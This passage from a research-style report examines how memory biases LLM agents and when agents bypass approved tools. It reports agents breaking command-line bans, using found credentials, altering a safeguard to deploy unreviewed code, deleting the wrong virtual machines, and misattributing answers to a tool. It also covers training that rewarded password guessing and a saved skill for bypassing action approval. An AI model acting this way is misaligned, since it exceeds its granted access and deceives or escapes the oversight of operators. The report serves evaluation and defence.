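Memory can also do damage without making the task fail. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless facts about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels. That memory can lead the agent to choose "quick" validation when merging a large product catalogue, although it should choose "comprehensive".

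The benchmark has 105 scenarios covering traits such as impatience and thrift. Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical settings in each scenario that moved in a harmful direction compared with a run without memory. Across eight models, the share was 38–83% with biased memories and 5–12% with neutral ones. An earlier version of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used a judge's scores and found the same effect in seven models.

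These figures describe a worst case. The researchers rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the drift as large as possible, and they don't estimate how often such drift occurs in ordinary use. When they moved the memories to different scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the tool's settings, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Real tools have similar settings. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. Attempts to induce drift succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one test, a memory about a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code project public, although health-privacy law covered the code.

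### Habits carried over from earlier tasks

A memory can be accurate and relevant and still mislead the agent. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 conversations in which something said earlier can lead the model into a mistake. In one, the model has to make 24 from a set of numbers. The earlier rounds need only basic arithmetic, but the new numbers, 4, 1, 1 and 1, require a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found this answer without memory, but with memory it kept trying the operations that had worked before.

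In other conversations, a model keeps using a strict file format after the user has moved on to a casual question, or withholds a standard emergency drug because a user once berated it for recommending that drug to a different patient. Gemini averaged 85.2% without memory and 54.7–71.2% with it, depending on which of five methods supplied the memory. Qwen3-30B averaged 81.8% without memory and 62.9–71.0% with it.

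The damage came from the traps rather than the extra text. On one group of tasks, the model scored 92.3% without the history, 94.4% with a harmless version of it, and 31.1% with the trap. However, every final question in the benchmark can be answered without memory, so it can measure how much memory hurts but not whether memory is worth having.

### Why warnings and filters can bring neglect back

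The obvious defence is to tell the agent to be careful with its memories. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that does this, and it raised Gemini's scores by 11–15 points and Qwen's by 3–4 without lowering either model's score on an ordinary memory test. But the prompt's four warnings seem to match the benchmark's four kinds of trap, so the prompt may help less with mistakes its writers didn't anticipate.

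Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. This reduced the share of harmful settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. They also tried a filter that removes irrelevant memories before the agent sees them. It removed every biased memory in their benchmark, but on 50 harder cases, where the link between memory and task was indirect, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. With this filter, the agent would still miss relevant memories, which is the problem automatic delivery is supposed to solve.

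Chen, Bai and Yuille measured this trade-off directly in a browser benchmark, also called MemTrapBench but unrelated to Wang and colleagues' work. Helpful notes raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate by 30.7 points, and misleading ones lowered it by 21.2. A warning to verify the note before acting reduced the damage from misleading notes by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0.

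If every note is either helpful or misleading in this way, and a share *q* is misleading, the warning is worthwhile when 17.2*q* > 11.0(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above about 39%. A developer whose notes are mostly sound would do better to find and remove the bad ones.

### A decision with numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is considering a standing instruction to search memory first. The agent would then search in 90% of tasks where a lookup is useful, up from 40%, and in 50% of tasks where it isn't, up from 5%. A useful lookup saves 5,000 tokens after subtracting the tokens it uses. A needless one wastes 2,000 on average, because the search uses 800 and the agent has a 12% chance of following an irrelevant note and wasting another 10,000.

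| Per 100 tasks | 20 opportunities | 60 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra useful lookups | 18 − 8 = 10 | 54 − 24 = 30 |
| Extra needless lookups | 40 − 4 = 36 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| Tokens saved | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens lost | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| Net benefit | −22,000 | +114,000 |

The same instruction loses 220 tokens per task in the first case and saves 1,140 in the second. In general, if *s* is the share of tasks that are opportunities, *B* is the net saving from a useful lookup and *L* is the loss from a needless one, the average benefit per task is

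0.50*sB* − 0.45(1 − *s*)*L*

With these values, the instruction breaks even when about 26% of tasks are opportunities.

The result also depends on what the agent does with irrelevant notes. If it always recognised and ignored them, a needless lookup would waste only the 800 tokens used for the search. The instruction would then save 212 tokens per task even with 20 opportunities. Improving the notes, or the agent's judgement of them, could therefore make a harmful instruction useful.

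A more selective remedy might be better when opportunities are few. Suppose event-triggered delivery reached 70% of opportunities and left needless use at 5%. With 20 opportunities, it would save 300 tokens per task, whereas the instruction would lose tokens. With 60, it would save 900, less than the instruction's 1,140. The more often the resource is relevant, the better a broad remedy does compared with a selective one.

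Tokens are the wrong unit if a missed note could lead to a deleted database, or if a needless note could lead to a public copy of private code. In those cases, the developer should also put a value on those outcomes or set a limit on how often they may happen.

### A test plan

A test needs tasks on which the resource helps and tasks on which it doesn't. The second kind reveals overuse, such as GPT-5.2's unnecessary reminders on *TriggerBench*. To sort the tasks, the developer can run each one several times without the resource and several times with its contents in the prompt. Tasks on which the agent reliably does better with the contents are opportunities to use the resource. The remaining tasks should include some with an irrelevant note in the store and some with an outdated or misleading one.

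The developer then needs new runs for the comparison. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' study, the 133 hard tasks were those the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts without memory. In three new attempts, still without memory, it solved 35.3% of them. A developer who reused the original runs as the baseline would credit much of that improvement to the remedy.

Each task should run under at least three conditions: without the resource, with the resource as it is now, and with the remedy. The memory store should stay fixed throughout, so that one run can't leave notes for the next. The agent shouldn't be able to find the answers elsewhere. In *MemDev-Bench*, the agent without memory solved 93% of a set of public coding tasks when it had open web access, often by finding the published fix, but 73% when those sources were blocked.

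| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed use | Share of opportunities at which the agent didn't open the resource, or opened it and didn't act on it |
| Overuse | Share of other tasks in which the agent opened the resource, with a separate count of those in which it followed an irrelevant or misleading note |
| Cost | Tokens, money and time per task, including any model calls that the memory system makes for itself |
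| Task success | Success rate for opportunities and for other tasks, reported separately |
| Rescue and harm | Tasks that change from failure to success and from success to failure, compared with the changes between two sets of runs without the resource |
| Side effects | Changes to important tool settings, even when the task succeeds |

An agent's resource use needs more than one measure because one can fall while another rises. When Chen, Liu and colleagues put complete records of earlier tasks in the prompt, the agent took about a third fewer steps, but on the hard tasks it read 2.5 to 5 times as many input tokens.

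The number of runs should depend on the rarest outcome that matters. About 15 runs with the remedy and 15 without it are usually enough to detect a rise in lookups from 40% to 90%. Detecting a rise in harmful failures from 5% to 10% takes about 430 of each, preferably spread over many tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. A small trial will therefore often detect an increase in use but miss an increase in harmful failures.

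Finally, the developer should weight the results by how often real tasks need the resource. If most don't, a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of task would favour broad remedies. The test is also worth repeating when the model changes, since the reassessment prompt that raised DeepSeek's loading rate by 23 points raised GPT-5.5's by one.

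## When an agent improvises instead of using an approved resource

An agent that skips an approved resource often does the job some other way. Suppose a company gives its customer service agent a refund tool. The tool rejects any refund over $500 unless a manager has approved it, and it records who requested each refund and why. The agent also has a command line, and it uses this to pay a $620 refund by writing directly to the payments database. The customer receives the right amount, so a test that checks only the result would count this as a success. But no manager approved the refund, and the tool's log has no record of it.

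### The safety argument

The argument that this is a safety problem has three premises:

1. Approved resources carry permissions, logs and tested procedures.
2. An agent that substitutes its own method may leave these unused.
3. Assurances that rest on them then fail.

The first premise is true of only some resources. The refund tool enforces a limit, a skill just gives advice, and a folder of the agent's own notes may contain nothing anyone has tested. An agent that ignores a note about where some code is may waste time, but it doesn't bypass a safeguard.

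Whether the second premise holds depends on where the safeguards are. A limit inside the refund tool applies only to refunds made with that tool, while a limit on the agent's database account applies however the agent makes the refund. A harness that logs every command will also log an improvised refund. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all of the model's tool use, both inside the company and for customers.

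The third premise holds if no other safeguard covers the same action. The failure can be hard to see. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 refunds a month and bypasses the tool for 1% of them. The tool's log will contain 9,900 refunds, all within the rules. An auditor will find the other 100 only by comparing the log with the payments.

The argument is therefore strongest where the safeguard is inside the resource and the agent has another way to get the same result.

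### An agent that searched the harness's own files

In Saha's repeated-compaction experiment, the agent without a memory store had to include ten invented facts in its final report on a sixteen-phase audit. Its summaries dropped the facts, and it broke a rule to recover them. The instructions for every phase told it to open files only with the reading tool and not to use the command line.

In the final phase, the agent used the command line to search session files that the harness had saved to disk, and copied all ten facts from them into its report. Saha traced the facts to those files and ruled the perfect score invalid. He could trace them because the harness had recorded the agent's commands, including the forbidden ones.

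The agent ran 260 commands against the rule, but only 38 of them (about 15%) were attempts to recover the facts. It used 152 to find its way around the code and the audit, and 70 to work on the report. The first violation came only after 15 compactions. The harness compacted the conversation about six times per phase on average, so the rule may sometimes have dropped out of the context before the next phase's instructions restated it. If so, the agent didn't knowingly break the rule on those occasions.

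The experiment shows this agent improvising when it had no approved way to recover the facts, so it is weak evidence of what an agent does when an approved source is available.

In the parallel run, where the harness redelivered the facts after every compaction, the agent ran no commands to look for them. But it still used the command line, and it launched three helper agents against instructions. Its store contained the ten facts but not the audit plan. The agent gradually lost track of the plan, skipped two phases, and began referring to a 52nd phase, although the audit had only sixteen. It searched the session files 37 times for a specification that had never existed. Delivering the facts seems to have removed one reason to improvise, but the agent then improvised to replace the plan. Larger models may behave differently from this small one.

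### Workarounds in system cards

System cards are reports that AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Several from 2026 describe agents working around missing or broken resources. The cases below come from the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

| Model | Obstacle | What the agent did |
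|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It had no tool for searching the company's internal knowledge base | Used a login token it found on the computer to put its question to a chatbot from the user's account |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A web interface was broken | Worked around the interface, despite instructions to use nothing else |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A job couldn't read its files | Copied stored credentials to another machine and restarted the job |
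| GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation | An application refused to let it add test users | Tried to add them directly to the database |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | A faulty security check blocked routine commands | Tried to get a command past the check, but another safeguard stopped it |

In each case the approved route was missing, broken or closed, so these cases aren't evidence that agents neglect working tools. They show what agents may do when they meet an obstacle, even if they could stop and ask. In another case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

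OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to read instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid. Training can encourage this. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. In a separate test with new, similar tasks, every Claude model Anthropic tried looked for or guessed credentials in every run. Anthropic then audited all its training environments for computer use and found that about half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. It has temporarily removed those environments from future training.

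Serious cases are rare in ordinary work. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials. The two companies count different things, so their rates aren't comparable, and both rates leave out anything the monitors missed.

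Workarounds are much more common just after an agent meets an obstacle. One of OpenAI's tests begins after the agent receives a warning, such as an access-denied message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a second test, another model had blocked the agent's command as unsafe and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around this refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that agents are more likely to comply with a clear refusal than with an error message that could be read as a technical fault.

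### Working out why an agent improvised

The agent that wrote to the payments database may not have seen the refund tool, or it may have forgotten the tool, judged it inferior, or knowingly avoided it. Each explanation calls for a different response. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has separate error categories for agents that never identify a tool and agents that identify the right tool but don't call it. The second category needs dividing further, because it could include both an agent that skips the tool because it seems slow and one that skips it to get around the tool's limits.

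| Explanation | Evidence in the log | Repeated trial | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't see the tool | The tool's name and description are missing from everything the model received | Add the definition | The agent uses the tool much more often |
| It forgot the tool | The agent saw or used the tool earlier, and then a compaction or a long stretch of other work followed | List the available tools again, without recommending any | The agent uses the tool much more often |
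| It judged the tool inferior | The agent compared methods, or tried the tool and met a delay or an error | Make the tool faster or repair the fault | The agent uses the tool much more often |
| It avoided the tool knowingly | The agent acknowledged that it had to use the tool, then took another route, and perhaps left this out of its final message | Lift the restriction, for instance by supplying a manager's approval in advance | The agent returns to the tool once the restriction no longer blocks the task |

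An investigator should first recover the exact text the model received just before it improvised. This text shows whether the tool was visible and whether anyone had told the agent it had to use the tool. If the text contains no such requirement, there is little basis for saying the agent knowingly broke a rule. It may have chosen between two methods that both seemed allowed.

An agent's written reasoning can support an explanation of its behavior, but an explanation may be true even if the reasoning never mentions it. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In the planted-solution study, the judge found no cases where agents rejected the solution out of suspicion, but it too could only read what the agents wrote.

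Repeated trials help when the log is ambiguous. In an invented example, an investigator saves the state of the refund task just before the agent writes to the database, then continues from it 40 times under each of four conditions. The agent uses the refund tool in 12 runs with no change, 34 with a fresh list of tools, 14 with a faster refund tool, and 13 with a manager's approval. Only the fresh list makes a large difference, so the agent had probably forgotten the tool. If the list had made no difference but the approval had raised the count to 35, the tool's limit would be the more likely cause. With 40 runs per condition, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

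Even in the second case, the agent may have mistaken the limit for a fault. The investigator can test this by replacing the tool's bare error code with a sentence explaining that refunds over $500 need a manager's approval. If the agent now stops and asks for approval, it had probably misunderstood the refusal.

Reminders can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In a pilot study, *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) compared agents with and without automatic prompts to reconsider after an error. When a testing program was missing in one task, the agent without prompts installed it, while the agent with prompts first tried to write alternative code and returned to installing the program only after more failures. A trial that adds a list of tools should therefore include a control in which the agent receives a message of similar length about something else.

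### Why a safety rule in an unread memory doesn't bind

Suppose an agent's memory contains a rule against deleting customer records during a legal dispute. A user asks the agent to free disk space, without mentioning customers or disputes. If the agent doesn't search its memory, or the search misses the rule, the rule has no effect on what it deletes. An operator who treats the stored rule as a safeguard is therefore relying on the agent to find it.

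Groff tested software meant to make such notes easier to find. It keeps a list of commitments, each with a date or a condition. When the date arrives or the condition is met, it moves the linked note up the search results. On the hard cases that similarity search had always missed, it put the right note in the top five results 95.5% of the time. But the test used a list of commitments that was already correct and complete. When another writer reworded 16 of the triggers, the software recognised only 13. That miss rate might be acceptable for reminders about invoices, but not for a rule against destroying evidence.

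The rule may also disappear from the store, because some memory systems delete notes that seem less useful. Groff cites research by Lin and colleagues that found this tends to remove constraints. A rule that prevents a rare accident seldom affects a task, so it can easily look useless. Groff's system uses importance only to rank notes, never to delete them.

Even if the rule reaches the agent, the agent may give it little weight. Saha's software labels each note it delivers as written by an AI session and not endorsed by any human, and tells the agent to verify it. That is sensible for ordinary notes, but a safety rule in the same store would get the same label.

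An agent can also break a rule given as a direct instruction, as happened with the command-line ban in both of Saha's long runs. While a dispute is open, it is safer for the operator to remove the agent's permission to delete customer records. The restriction should apply to the agent's account as well as its deletion tool, or the agent could delete the records another way.

### When improvising is the right choice

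Users often want an agent to find another way when a tool is broken or missing. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) treats switching to a designated substitute as the best response to a broken tool. Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model did this in more than 77% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covers 1,920 trials with six models, agents recovered in 39.9% of trials when a tool was missing. For comparison, two runs with no faults agreed 63.3% of the time. Banning all workarounds would probably prevent many of these recoveries.

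A substitute that someone has designated in advance is itself an approved resource. Cases are harder when the user wants a result and the operator has restricted how to get it. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra altered the safeguard and tried again. Such a safeguard may also protect colleagues and customers who had no say in the user's request.

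Clear instructions about when to ask can reduce this conflict. In OpenAI's tests of office work, there was a safe way to complete every task. When the agent received a policy stating which actions needed the user's approval, the share of runs with harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

Approved tools can also be faulty. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, describes results that are cut short, lack essential details or come from a search whose filter was unavailable. An agent that trusts such a result may mislead the user, so improvising could be the better choice.

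Agents aren't good at telling which results to distrust. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. At these rates, if a tool returned a plausible wrong value in 50 of 1,000 trials and worked correctly in the rest, agents would correctly suspect about 29 results and wrongly suspect about 255, so only about one suspicion in ten would be right. That is enough to justify a second check or a question to the user, but not replacing the result without telling the user.

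When an agent doesn't report that a tool is faulty, developers also may not know to repair it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The agent gave the right answer but claimed it came from the tool. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found a more innocent explanation than intent to deceive. Still, a developer who read only the agent's answer would have had no reason to suspect the tool.

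Better error messages can prevent much of this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response made the failure explicit, they reported it honestly. When the prompt included one added sentence naming a failure state, dishonest answers fell about tenfold.

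Ignoring a memory can also protect the user, because some failures come from following notes that are out of date or that an attacker planted. Saha cites research that found simple filters weren't enough to stop planted notes that stay dormant until a later event triggers them.

Agents can also save bad procedures in their own stores of notes and skills. While the software that approves agents' actions was down, a near-final version of Claude Fable 5.1 built a workaround for future outages and saved it as a skill. A later agent that consulted its skills might find this one alongside approved procedures and follow it. Operators therefore need to approve individual notes and skills rather than a whole store. They can keep human-written rules where the agent can't edit them, review any skill an agent writes before other agents can load it, and have agents report which notes they set aside and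 why.
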